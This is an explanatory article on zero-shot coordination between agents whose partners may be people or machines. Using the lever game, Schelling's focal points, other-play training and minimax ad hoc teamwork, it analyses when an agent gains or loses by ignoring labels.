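# Whether coordinating agents should ignore labels or use them when partners include both people and machines

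## Matching a stranger's choice with and without labels

In a coordination game, players gain only if their choices fit together. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road, for example, can both keep left or both keep right, as long as they do the same. Friends can settle the matter by talking, and people who play together often fall into a habit, but strangers can't rely on either. AI researchers call the strangers' version zero-shot coordination, in which an agent plays a cooperative game with a partner it has never met, with no prior agreement or shared training.

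### The lever game

The field's standard example comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). Two strangers each pull one of the same ten levers without communicating. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers are indistinguishable, so neither player can do better than pull one at random. They match one time in ten, for an expected payoff of 0.1.

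Now lower the payoff of a single lever to 0.9 and leave the other nine at 1. This looks like a slightly worse game, since one payoff has fallen and none has risen, but strangers can do far better in it. If both go for a lever that pays 1, each has to choose among nine identical levers, they match with probability 1/9, and they expect about 0.11. If both go for the odd lever, they always match, because there is only one, and they earn 0.9. Mixing the two plans does not help. Let each player pull the odd lever with probability p and otherwise pull one of the nine at random. The expected payoff is then

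0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

where the first term covers the case in which both pull the odd lever and the second covers the case in which both choose among the nine and happen to match. This curve bends upwards, so its highest point lies at one of its ends, and p = 1 gives about eight times as much as p = 0.

Self-play, the usual way of training cooperative agents, misses this answer. A learning algorithm controls both players during training and improves them together, so the pair can settle on any one of the levers that pay 1 and earn the full point every time. As Hu and colleagues point out, an algorithm that uses self-play to maximise the team's score would never choose the 0.9 lever. A separate training run will usually settle on a different lever. The self-play score is what agents earn when paired with the partners they trained with, and the cross-play score is what they earn when paired with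 agents from separate training runs. For two-player games, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, compute the cross-play score of two trained pairs by averaging over both ways of mixing them (the first player of one pair with the second player of the other, and the reverse). They take a large gap between the self-play and cross-play scores as a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions. In the lever game, the self-play score is 1, and the cross-play score is about 0.11 if training runs land evenly on the nine levers.

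The same failure could cause damage outside a toy game. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that learn to avoid collisions through self-play. Some training runs produce robots that swerve left and others produce ones that swerve right, so robots from different runs crash into each other half the time.

### Labels, salience and focal points

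The figure of 0.11 holds only if the nine equal levers look alike to both players. Suppose one lever is red. Its colour is a label, which is a feature of an option, such as its name, colour or position, that does not affect the payoffs. Two people would probably not choose at random, because each would notice the red lever and expect the other to have noticed it too.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described this kind of reasoning in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In his opening case, a man loses his wife in a department store, and they have not agreed on a place to meet. He cannot simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, which depends on what he predicts about her, and so on. A meeting place helps them if it is so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious. Schelling tried similar puzzles on what he called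 an unscientific sample. Asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. Asked where in New York City they would meet someone without having arranged a place, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone who had to name an hour chose noon.

By these rough figures, a player who uses the labels and says heads matches a random partner from a population like Schelling's with probability 36/42, or 86%, while a player who ignores them and tosses a coin matches half the time. Experimenters have since measured the effect of labels under controlled conditions.

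A focal point is an option that players converge on in this way, without communicating, because each expects the others to notice it. Salience is how much an option stands out to a given population of players. Schelling observed that prominence depends on time, place and who the people are, and he suspected that Grand Central was such a popular choice because his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut. He illustrated the general point with a group of people lost in a flat, open area and trying to meet. If the area is a circle, ordinary people may well head for its centre, but only people with mathematical training would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular shape.

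In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) give each equilibrium of a game (a combination of choices where no player gains by changing only their own choice) a salience score and define the focal point as the equilibrium with the highest score. A single focal point then exists only under strong assumptions, such as all players sharing the same scores and breaking ties in the same way.

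Schelling also thought uniqueness matters as much as prominence. He gave some respondents a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to find each other. The eleven who chose the house all met, and the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. This complicates the lever game for people, because the 0.9 lever is unique too. A person may pull the red lever because it is red, or the 0.9 lever because no other lever has its payoff. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) built a game with a similar conflict, in which one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another carries a "big red arrow". Most of the language models they tested switched between the two.

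Hu and colleagues knew the literature on focal points but deliberately set it aside, defining zero-shot coordination as the special case in which the players share no outside features that could serve as labels. This assumption can be reasonable for machines, because two companies that write software for the same task may number the actions differently, so "pull lever 4" would mean different things in the two programs. Treutlein and colleagues formalized the assumption. In their version, each designer receives a separately and randomly relabelled copy of the game, trains agents on that copy, and only then learns how well the agents do together in the original. Agents trained under these rules can't use the levers' paint to coordinate. But two people in front of the same ten levers can both see the paint and use it as a label, and so can a machine with a camera that stands next to one of them.

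### Symmetries and other-play

A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's options and situations that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, so there are 9! = 362,880 symmetries, including the one that moves nothing. A reshuffling that moves the 0.9 lever is not a symmetry, because it changes what some levers pay. Painting a lever red does not reduce the number of symmetries, because it changes neither the rules nor the payoffs.

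In games with several moves, a symmetry has to relabel more than the options. Hu and colleagues define it as a one-to-one relabelling of a game's states, actions and players' observations that preserves the rewards and the probabilities of each state transition and observation. In their example, a robot is in a room with its goal in the middle, and flipping the room top to bottom changes nothing of substance as long as "up" and "down" also swap. Their main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, and the symmetries they used there were the permutations of the five card colours.

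A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history of play. An invariant policy treats options related by a symmetry alike, so relabelling them does not change how it plays. In symbols,

π(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ) for every symmetry φ,

where π is the policy, a is an action and τ is the history so far. In the lever game this leaves a single number free, the probability p of pulling the odd lever, because the nine others must share the remainder equally. The calculation with p above therefore covered every invariant policy that two such players could share. In heads or tails an invariant policy has no freedom at all. The two sides are interchangeable, so it must choose each with probability one half.

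In games with people, the opposite of an invariant policy is a salient-label policy, which picks the option people are most likely to choose because of its label. It picks heads over tails, and it picks the red lever if more people pull that lever than any other painted or numbered one.

Other-play is the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed for finding good invariant policies. It pairs an agent with randomly relabelled copies of itself, so that the agent cannot rely on arbitrary labels. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂), where J is the expected total payoff, π₁ is the policy of the first player and π₂ that of the second. Other-play changes one term:

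π* = arg max over π of E_{φ∼Φ} [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here π is the pair (π₁, π₂), and Φ is the set of all symmetries of the game. The subscript φ∼Φ means that φ is drawn at random from Φ, with equal probability for each symmetry, and φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after the relabelling. E is the average over these draws, and "arg max" selects the pair π* with the highest average.

The lever game shows what the extra φ does. If two players both always pull lever 3, which pays 1, they score 1 in self-play. Under other-play, the relabelling sends the second player to any of the nine levers that pay 1 with equal probability, so the pair averages 1/9. If both always pull the 0.9 lever, they still score 0.9 because no symmetry moves that lever. Hu and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy's other-play score equals the payoff when each player independently draws a random relabelling of that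 policy. A programmer can therefore implement other-play by giving each agent its own random relabelling in every training episode, without otherwise changing the learning algorithm. Hu and colleagues also argue that other-play is the best reply to a partner who uses other-play.

The method can remove only the conventions that rest on a symmetry. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that the method's performance depends on which symmetries the game has. Treutlein and colleagues found a subtler gap in a game of two levers and two rounds, where a match earns 1 and a mismatch costs 1. Both players start at random. If they match, they can both repeat their lever in the second round or both switch to the other one. Either habit earns 0.5 on average over the two rounds, and both are optimal by the standard of other-play. But if one player repeats and the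 other switches, they lose 0.5 on average even though both ignore the labels, because every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second.

### Three kinds of machine partner

How well any policy does with machines depends on how those machines choose.

*Invariant machines* ignore labels. An agent trained by other-play is the main example, and in the lever game it pulls the 0.9 lever.

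*Machines with arbitrary conventions* have settled on one of several equivalent options during their own training. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. A convention learned in self-play meets this definition within its training run, but a newcomer has no way to guess it. Treutlein and colleagues note that the best reply to a population of self-play agents in the lever game is to choose at random among the nine levers with a payoff of 1. Pulling the 0.9 lever with these agents earns nothing.

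Machines that read labels roughly as people do would pull the red lever when people would. Language models are the obvious candidates because they learn from human text, but "roughly" allows for large differences. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that when an experiment rewarded matching answers, two people agreed 31% of the time and copies of the same language model agreed 72% of the time. High agreement among copies does not show that the model picks what people pick. Aharon and colleagues found that models rely on cues such as the order of the options where people use cultural knowledge.

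A single model can also fall between these kinds. In one game that Hayler and colleagues used, a player sees a cat or a dog, and a partner behind a wall has to guess which it is. The first player can give up 5 points to remove the wall and reveal the animal, or can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off. Gemini 3 Pro mapped light on to cat, GPT-5.2 mapped it to dog, and each treated its own mapping as the natural one. Both models used the words in the game's description, but each arrived at an arbitrary convention.

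The table gives the expected payoff of three simple policies in the lever game when one of the nine equal levers is painted red, assuming that arbitrary conventions are spread evenly across those nine. A partner who reads labels pulls the red lever with probability s and the 0.9 lever with probability r.

| Partner | Pull the 0.9 lever | Pull the red lever | Pull one of the nine at random |
|---|---|---|---|
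| Invariant machine | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine with an arbitrary convention | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Person, or machine that reads labels as people do | 0.9r | s | (1 − r)/9 |

### The partner mix and the price of invariance

An agent in use will often meet both people and machines, and it may have to choose before it knows which it is facing. The partner mix, q, is the share of its partners who are people, and the remaining 1 − q are machines. If H(π) is the expected payoff of policy π with a person and M(π) its expected payoff with a machine, the policy earns on average

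V(π) = q·H(π) + (1 − q)·M(π)

The price of invariance is the best expected payoff of any policy minus the best expected payoff of an invariant policy, for a given partner mix:

price(q) = max over all π of V(π) − max over invariant π of V(π)

The loss from requiring an invariant policy is never negative, because the policies in the first term include every invariant policy. It is zero whenever some invariant policy does at least as well as every other policy. The loss depends on both the number and the kind of machines, because M(π) differs across the three kinds.

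Heads or tails is the simplest case. Suppose a match is worth 1, every partner is a person (q = 1), and people answer as Schelling's respondents did. Saying heads then earns 0.86, while an invariant policy earns 0.50, which is 0.36 less. The lever game is less clear-cut because an invariant policy can choose the 0.9 lever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people pull the red lever and 30% pull the 0.9 lever. The red lever then earns 0.60 and the 0.9 lever earns 0.27, so an invariant policy loses 0.33. If the two percentages are swapped, the red lever earns 0.30 and the 0.9 lever earns 0.54, so an invariant policy loses nothing. The loss from ignoring a label that people notice therefore depends on how many of them act on it and what the rest do.

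Hu and colleagues concede that if designers could accurately predict what people will do, they would only need to compute the best reply to that prediction to coordinate with people. But following human labels is risky with other partners. An agent that pulls the red lever scores nothing with an invariant machine, when it would have scored 0.9 by pulling the odd lever. For which mixes of partners does ignoring labels score higher, and how much lower does it score for the rest?

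## The best policy in theory when the share of human partners is known

A designer who knows q, and who also knows how people and machines choose, can simply calculate the best policy. The nearest research field is ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to work with teammates it did not train with. Treutlein and colleagues describe that problem as finding a best reply to a distribution over team members. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, write it as

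π* = arg max over π of E_{πⱼ∼Π} [ J(π, πⱼ) ]

where Π is a set of partner policies, πⱼ is a partner picked from it at random, and J is the expected payoff, averaged over the positions the agent might fill in the team. Hammond and colleagues give every partner in the set the same weight. With a mix of people and machines only the weights change, so that people together get q and machines get 1 − q. If the game consists of one simultaneous choice, the solution takes a few lines of arithmetic.

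### Why a single option is always a best reply

Take a matching game with n options. If both players pick option i they earn vᵢ, and if their picks differ they earn nothing. A person picks option i with probability hᵢ and a machine picks it with probability mᵢ. An agent that can't tell which it is facing in effect plays against an average partner, who picks option i with probability

bᵢ = q·hᵢ + (1 − q)·mᵢ

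This works even if no one in the population chooses at random. A mixed strategy is a rule that picks among actions with fixed probabilities. In one interpretation discussed in *Lecture 14* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001), these probabilities are the frequencies with which members of a large population use each action. If 60 people in a crowd of 100 always pull the red lever and the other 40 always pull lever 7, an agent that meets one of them at random is in the same position as an agent whose partner pulls the red lever with probability 0.6.

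Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent picks option i. Its expected payoff is

V = p₁v₁b₁ + p₂v₂b₂ + … + pₙvₙbₙ

This expression is linear in the agent's own probabilities, because each pᵢ multiplies a fixed number, vᵢbᵢ, which is what the agent would earn by always picking option i. V is therefore a weighted average of these n numbers and can't exceed the largest of them, so an agent that always picks the option with the highest vᵢbᵢ does at least as well as any other. Osborne and Rubinstein make the same point for finite games in general. If a player sometimes uses an action that is not a best reply, shifting that probability to a best reply raises the payoff.

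Randomising can still be a best reply, but only among options that tie for the highest expected payoff. Against self-play agents in the lever game, always pulling lever 3 does as well as choosing at random among the nine levers that pay 1.

The payoff in the previous section was a curve because both players used the same p, so changing the agent's policy also changed its partner's. Here, the partners' policies stay fixed when the agent's changes.

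An invariant policy has less freedom, because it can only choose among classes of interchangeable options and then pick at random within a class. Suppose a class C has k options that each pay v, and the average partner picks something from that class with probability B. An agent that puts all its probability on the class earns vB/k. The total is again linear, this time in the probabilities of the classes, so some single class is always a best choice for an invariant agent. The price of invariance becomes

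price(q) = (highest vᵢbᵢ of any option) − (highest vB/k of any class)

An agent loses nothing by ignoring labels if the best option is alone in its class, as the 0.9 lever is. It also loses nothing if partners spread their choices evenly over the class that contains the best option, because labels then don't help predict which option in that class a partner will choose.

### Games in which every option pays the same

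If all n options have a payoff of 1, they form one class, and an invariant agent must choose each with probability 1/n. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* proves a version of this for pairs of players, who must choose uniformly if both ignore the names of the options and neither relies on being "player 1" or "player 2".

The one real advantage of uniform choice is that it guarantees an expected payoff of 1/n against any partner, even one trying to avoid a match, because the agent picks the partner's option with probability 1/n whatever that option is. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* also proves that no policy can guarantee more, since every policy earns exactly 1/n against a partner who chooses uniformly. The guarantee is 0.5 in heads or tails and 0.1 with ten equal levers.

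An agent that always pulls the red lever has no such guarantee, since it earns nothing with a partner who never pulls it. When the designer knows the mix, however, the guarantee may not be worth anything. Let s be the probability that a person picks the salient option, which is the option people choose most often because of its label. If the machines choose uniformly, the salient option earns qs + (1 − q)/n and uniform choice earns 1/n, so

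price(q) = q(s − 1/n)

The machines drop out of the formula because every choice matches a uniform partner equally often. Following the label makes no difference with them and gains s − 1/n with each person. The gain can't be negative, because the most popular of n options must attract at least 1/n of the choices. With ten levers and s = 0.6, an invariant agent loses 0.05 per game if one partner in ten is a person and 0.25 if half are. This game has no threshold below which ignoring the paint would be better, and even one person among a thousand uniform machines makes the red lever a slightly better choice.

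The same formula applies to machines with arbitrary conventions if those conventions are spread evenly over all n options. Each machine always pulls its own lever, but a machine picked at random pulls any given lever with probability 1/n. Hammond and colleagues use a similar game, in which two players choose among ten equal levers twice and see each other's first choice before the second. They say that an agent with an unknown teammate has no way to coordinate in the first round, which is correct when partners' habits come from separate training runs but not when some partners are people and one lever is red.

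Their training method pairs the agent with randomly relabelled versions of its training partners, so that it meets many more conventions and learns to adapt to them. They illustrate it with a traffic conductor who doesn't know which colours the drivers take to mean stop and go. After relabelling, drivers who all stop at red look like drivers who might stop at any colour. This prepares the agent well for drivers with arbitrary colour codes, but nearly all human drivers stop at red, and relabelling them would discard the most useful fact about them. In the lever game, it would make people who pull the red lever 60% of the time seem to pull each lever 10% of the time.

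Whether an agent "ignores labels" also depends on which relabellings count as symmetries. In *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008) imagine players who ask game theorists for advice about a game they have never seen. The advisers must recommend an equilibrium and give interchangeable options equal probability. If four identical objects lie on a table, each worth $12 to players who pick the same one, the advisers can only recommend choosing at random. If one object has a different shape, they may recommend it because it is the only one of its kind, even if neither player has seen that shape before. If there are two objects of each shape, no object is unique, so the players need a shared ranking of the shapes, and even then they must pick at random between two identical objects.

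By the standard of Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, an agent that pulls the only red lever does treat interchangeable options alike, because the lever's color distinguishes it from the others. The loss from invariance therefore comes from leaving color out of the description of the game, and an agent that included it could avoid that loss.

All these formulas assume that machines don't concentrate on an option that people rarely choose. Suppose the machines never pull the red lever. Pulling it then earns qs. When q is below 1/(ns), or one in six with ten levers and s = 0.6, this is less than the 1/n that an invariant policy earns by choosing uniformly. The best policy that uses labels would still earn more than the invariant one, because a designer who knew which lever the machines preferred would have the agent pull that one.

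### The lever game with invariant machines

An odd payoff changes the comparison because it gives agents that ignore labels something to agree on. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics also consider this case. Three of their four objects still pay $12, but the fourth pays $x. Their advisers now have three possible recommendations for two players:

- Both take the odd object and earn x.
- Both choose at random among the other three, match a third of the time, and earn 4 on average.
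- Both mix over all four objects, with probability x/(12 + 3x) on each of the $12 objects and the rest on the odd one.

The odd object is the best of these if x is above 4. In the lever game, the same reasoning gives a cut-off of 1/9, or about 0.11. The odd lever's reward is 0.9, so invariant agents do best together by choosing it.

When both players mix over all the options, they always earn less than they would with either of the other recommendations. But mixing is useful when the partner is unpredictable. The agent sets its probabilities so that each option's probability times its payoff is the same, and it then earns the same amount on average whatever its partner does. In the lever game, such an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability 0.110 and each other lever with probability 0.099. This guarantees it an average of 0.099, the highest guarantee available in that game. An agent that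 always pulls the 0.9 lever has no guarantee, because it earns nothing unless its partner pulls that lever too.

With invariant machines that bet pays off, because they all pull the 0.9 lever. Let one of the nine equal levers be red again. As before, people pull the red lever with probability s and the 0.9 lever with probability r. The two serious candidates earn

red lever: qs

0.9 lever: 0.9[(1 − q) + qr]

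The red lever matches only the people who pull it. The 0.9 lever matches every machine, and also the people who choose it because its payoff is different. Setting the two equal gives qs = 0.9 − 0.9q(1 − r). Collecting the terms in q on one side gives the share of people at which the best policy changes:

q* = 0.9 / (s + 0.9(1 − r))

The numerator is the 0.9 lever's lead when every partner is a machine. The denominator is how fast that lead shrinks as people replace machines, since the red lever gains s and the 0.9 lever loses 0.9(1 − r).

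Suppose that 60% of people pull the red lever, 20% pull the 0.9 lever and the rest spread evenly over the eight unpainted levers. With s = 0.6 and r = 0.2, q* is 0.9/1.32, or about 0.68. If people make up less than 68% of the partners, pulling the 0.9 lever is the best policy, and since that policy is invariant, requiring invariance loses nothing. At q = 0.5, for example, following the label to the red lever earns 0.30, while pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.54. Above the threshold, the loss from requiring invariance is 1.32q − 0.9, which is 0.29 at q = 0.9 and 0.42 when every partner is a person.

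The table gives the threshold for other values of s and r.

| Share of people who pull the red lever | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.88 | No threshold: the 0.9 lever wins at every mix |
| s = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| s = 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.59 | Impossible, since s + r would exceed 1 |

The thresholds are high because invariant machines all choose the same lever, while people choose different ones. Even if every person pulled the red lever, q* would be 0.9/1.9, so ignoring the paint would still be best until people made up 47% of the partners.

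At the other extreme, the threshold reaches 1 when s = 0.9r. If s is no larger than that, an invariant policy is best at every mix, even when every partner is a person. For instance, when 40% of people pull the 0.9 lever, the red lever can be worth pulling only if more than 36% of people pull it.

If hardly anyone pulls the 0.9 lever and nearly all partners are people, an invariant agent does better to choose at random among the other nine. With only people as partners, this happens when r is below about 0.11. The threshold doesn't change, but above it the agent then loses slightly less by ignoring labels than the comparison with the 0.9 lever suggests.

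In games with more than one round, an agent needs to know how the machines play across rounds, not just that they are invariant. Its options are whole plans, such as "repeat my lever if we matched", and the linear argument applies to them in the same way. In the two-round game that Treutlein and colleagues constructed, suppose that after a match a share w of the machines repeats and the rest switch. An agent that repeats then expects to earn w − 0.5 over the two rounds, and one that switches expects 0.5 − w. The best reply is to do what most of the machines do. If they split evenly, both plans earn zero on average.

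Treutlein and colleagues also tested a way for designers to avoid that split. Each designer trains up to 32 policies with other-play, scores them with a fixed, shared function that does not depend on the labels, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Agents chosen this way performed almost as well as possible when paired with one another. But the designers have to agree on the scoring function beforehand, and Treutlein and colleagues object that zero-shot coordination is meant to rule out such arbitrary agreements.

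### Machines with arbitrary conventions and machines that read labels

The result changes in the lever game with the same illustrative people (s = 0.6, r = 0.2) and an even mix of people and machines if the machines are self-play agents whose conventions are spread evenly over the nine levers that pay 1. The red lever then earns 0.30 from people and 0.06 from machines, or 0.36 in all. An invariant agent can earn 0.09 from the 0.9 lever, all of it from people, or 0.10 by choosing at random among the other nine. Invariance therefore lowers the best achievable payoff by about 0.26, whereas with invariant machines it made no difference at the same q.

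An agent trained with other-play would lose slightly more than that, because it pulls the 0.9 lever whatever the mix of partners. The difference is clearest when every partner is a self-play agent. An agent can then ignore labels without losing anything, because choosing at random among the other nine levers is a best reply. An other-play agent earns nothing with these partners, although its policy is the right invariant one when its partners are also trained with other-play.

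An agent that ignores labels loses far more if the machines always pull the red lever. At q = 0.5, pulling the red lever earns 0.30 from people and 0.50 from machines, or 0.80 in total. The best invariant policy still earns 0.10, so the loss is 0.70. An invariant agent can't favour one of the nine levers over another, so it earns the same from machines that all pull the red lever as from machines spread over the nine. The loss rises from 0.26 to 0.70 only because an agent that uses labels can earn more.

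| Price of invariance (s = 0.6, r = 0.2) | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant machines | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Machines with arbitrary conventions | 0 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Machines that always pull the red lever | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

In the bottom row, an agent loses less by ignoring labels as the share of people rises, because the machines in that row follow the label more reliably than people do.

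Ignoring labels thus protects an agent when its machine partners ignore labels too, but it gives little protection against machines in general. If the agent knows nothing about the machine, the most it can guarantee itself in the lever game is the 0.099 from the mixture over all ten levers.

Real populations may contain several kinds of machine at once. Payoffs are also linear in the mix of partners, so they can be averaged across the kinds. Suppose people are still 50% of partners, some of the machines are invariant, and the others have arbitrary conventions. The 0.9 lever is then the best choice only if at least 53% of the machines are invariant. That threshold rises to 75% if the other machines always pull the red lever. Knowing that half of an agent's partners are machines is therefore not enough to decide whether the agent should ignore labels.

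Machines that use labels may also use different ones from people, and Aharon and colleagues warn against assuming that language models share people's cultural and perceptual background. Suppose that the machines all pull the leftmost lever, which is unpainted and chosen by only 2.5% of people. At q = 0.5, the leftmost lever earns 0.51, the red lever 0.30 and the best invariant policy 0.10. The best policy therefore uses the machines' label. An agent that followed people's choices and pulled the red lever would recover only about half of what an invariant agent gives up.

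### Which numbers have to come from measurement

The rules of the game set the payoffs and the number of options, which determine the guarantees of 1/n and 0.099. The values s = 0.6 and r = 0.2 are invented to make the arithmetic concrete, as are the machines that always pull one lever or spread themselves evenly. For a real decision, a designer would need to measure s and r among the people the agent will meet, how often its machine partners pick each option, and how many of its partners are people.

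The threshold q* is only moderately sensitive to errors about people. With the other illustrative values unchanged, it rises from 0.68 to 0.74 if s is 0.5 rather than 0.6, and to 0.73 if r is 0.3 rather than 0.2. A mistake about the kind of machine matters much more, since at q = 0.5 it can change the loss from zero to 0.70.

Experimenters usually report the agreement rate, the probability that two randomly drawn players give the same answer, rather than s. When a match is worth 1, the agreement rate is also the two players' expected payoff, as *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* notes. It is not the expected payoff of an agent that always picks the most popular answer. In Schelling's heads-or-tails question, two of his respondents picked at random would have matched about 75% of the time. An agent that always said heads would have matched a random respondent 86% of the time, because it would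 never have said tails.

The agreement rate does put limits on s. It is the sum of the squares of the probabilities hᵢ. That sum is at least s², since s² is one of its terms, and at most s, since no hᵢ is larger than s. If A is the agreement rate, then

A ≤ s ≤ √A

For example, people in the experiment mentioned earlier agreed with each other 31% of the time, so the most popular answer drew between 31% and 56% of responses on average.

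No such shortcut exists for r, because most experiments on focal points give every option the same payoff. To estimate r, an experimenter has to offer people a game like the lever game, in which one option has a conspicuous label and another has an unusual payoff. The players' beliefs about their partners also matter, because someone who expects to meet an invariant machine has a good reason to pull the 0.9 lever.

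## The best policy in theory when the share is unknown, partners can be recognised or other designers respond

The threshold of 0.68 helps a designer only if they know which side of it the mix of partners will fall on. In the same lever game with invariant machines, 60% of people pull the red lever and 20% pull the 0.9 lever. Suppose the designer knows all of this but not q.

### Three rules for an unknown mix

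Let x be the probability that the agent pulls the red lever, and let it pull the 0.9 lever otherwise. The eight unpainted levers are not worth considering, because no machine and only 2.5% of people choose any one of them. The agent's expected payoff is

V(x, q) = 0.6qx + (0.9 − 0.72q)(1 − x)

where 0.9 − 0.72q is what the 0.9 lever earns. That is 0.9 if every partner is a machine and 0.18 if every partner is a person.

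A designer can choose x by averaging over a belief about q. Since V is linear in q, only the mean of the belief matters. If the designer thinks every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the mean is 0.5, which is below 0.68, so the agent should always pull the 0.9 lever. The same holds if the designer is certain that half the partners are people, or thinks they are either all people or all machines, with equal chances.

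A designer who doesn't trust any such belief can minimise the largest regret instead. Regret is the best payoff available at a given q minus what the agent earns there. Below the threshold the agent regrets pulling the red lever, and its regret is (0.9 − 1.32q)x. Above it the agent regrets pulling the 0.9 lever, and its regret is (1.32q − 0.9)(1 − x). Both grow with the distance from the threshold, so the largest regret occurs at q = 0, where it is 0.9x, or at q = 1, where it is 0.42(1 − x). Raising x lowers one and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

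0.9x = 0.42(1 − x), so x = 0.42/1.32 ≈ 0.32

The largest regret is then 0.29, compared with 0.42 for an agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever. If the designer can narrow q to a range that contains the threshold, the same calculation sets x to the fraction of that range above the threshold. With q between 0.4 and 0.8, for example, x is 0.30 and the largest regret is 0.11.

The third rule maximises the worst-case payoff. The agent earns 0.9(1 − x) if every partner is a machine and 0.18 + 0.42x if every partner is a person. The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at x = 0.72/1.32, or about 0.55. The agent then earns 0.41 at every q, because its payoff is linear in q and equal at both ends. Always pulling the 0.9 lever guarantees only 0.18, and no invariant policy guarantees more.

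| Rule | Probability of pulling the red lever | Payoff at q = 0 | Payoff at q = 0.5 | Payoff at q = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over a belief with a mean below 0.68 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Average over a belief with a mean above 0.68 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Minimise the largest regret | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Maximise the worst case | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

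An agent that is cautious about the mix therefore still uses labels. The most cautious of these agents pulls the red lever more than half the time, because an invariant agent does worst when all its partners are people.

This depends on what the designer is unsure of. Here the agent still knows how people and machines choose. If it knew nothing about its partners, its best guarantee would be 0.099, from the mixture over all ten levers described earlier, and that mixture is invariant. The guarantee shrinks gradually between these extremes. For example, if only 50% of people turn out to pull the red lever, and the rest of them move to unpainted levers, the worst-case agent's guarantee falls from 0.41 to 0.35.

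Caution also lowers the average score if every share is equally likely. The worst-case agent then scores 0.13 less per game on average than one that always pulls the 0.9 lever, and the regret-minimising agent scores 0.08 less. Whether that loss is reasonable depends on how bad a low score would be. Pulling different levers is harmless, but failing to coordinate could do damage if it made two robots collide.

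### Training for the worst mix of partners

Researchers have trained agents by the same three rules in games too large to solve by hand. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, treat the choice of partners as a game against nature. The agent picks a policy π, nature picks the distribution β over partners that is worst for it, and the agent solves

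max over π of min over β of U(π, β)

where U is the expected payoff. For a finite set of partners they show that the order of the choices makes no difference, since nature can do no more harm by moving second than by moving first. In the lever game nature's worst choice is q = 0.68, the threshold itself. At that share every mixture of the two levers earns 0.41, but only the mixture with x = 0.55 keeps earning 0.41 when the share changes. Villin and colleagues make the corresponding point in general: a best reply to the worst distribution is guaranteed to do well only on that distribution.

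Their training algorithm alternates between giving more weight to the partners with whom the agent scores lowest (or has the most regret) and improving the agent against the new weights. They compared the resulting agents with one trained on equal weights, which corresponds to averaging over a belief.

Their first test was a three-round prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays each player 4 per round, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. With the nine partners used in training, each rule did best on its own measure. Equal weights gave the highest average score (8.54), the worst-case rule gave the highest minimum score (3.00), and the regret rule gave the lowest maximum regret (3.79). The worst-case agent had prepared for a partner who always defects, against whom the most anyone can score is 3. It had too little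 practice with cooperative partners to learn how to respond to them, and its maximum regret was 9.00.

Villin and colleagues recommend the worst-case rule when a score below some level must never occur, as in surgery. But the rule can fail to distinguish between policies if one possible partner is impossible to work with. If one machine in the lever game has jammed and never pulls anything, for example, every policy earns zero with it, so they all have the same worst case. The regret rule is unaffected because no policy could have done better with that machine. However, the designer must first compute the best achievable score with every partner, which takes a lot of computation in large games.

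In a cooking game in which an agent and a machine partner deliver soups for 20 points each, the worst-case agent averaged 196 points with new partners and the equal-weights agent averaged 151. With their most difficult new partners, they scored 66 and 34 respectively. These results are weaker evidence for the worst-case rule than they appear, because the worst-case agent also had the higher average with the training partners (267 against 210), which is the average that equal weights are supposed to maximise. The equal-weights agent had evidently not finished learning. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting weights made learning easier by acting as a curriculum, which is a benefit of the training method rather than of the decision rule.

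They also prove that the guarantee carries over to new partners who behave similarly to the training partners, but the possible loss grows with the square of the number of rounds. In their prisoner's dilemma, the bound allows a loss of 11.25 points, more than the whole guarantee of 3. In the experiment, however, the worst score with new partners was still 3.00.

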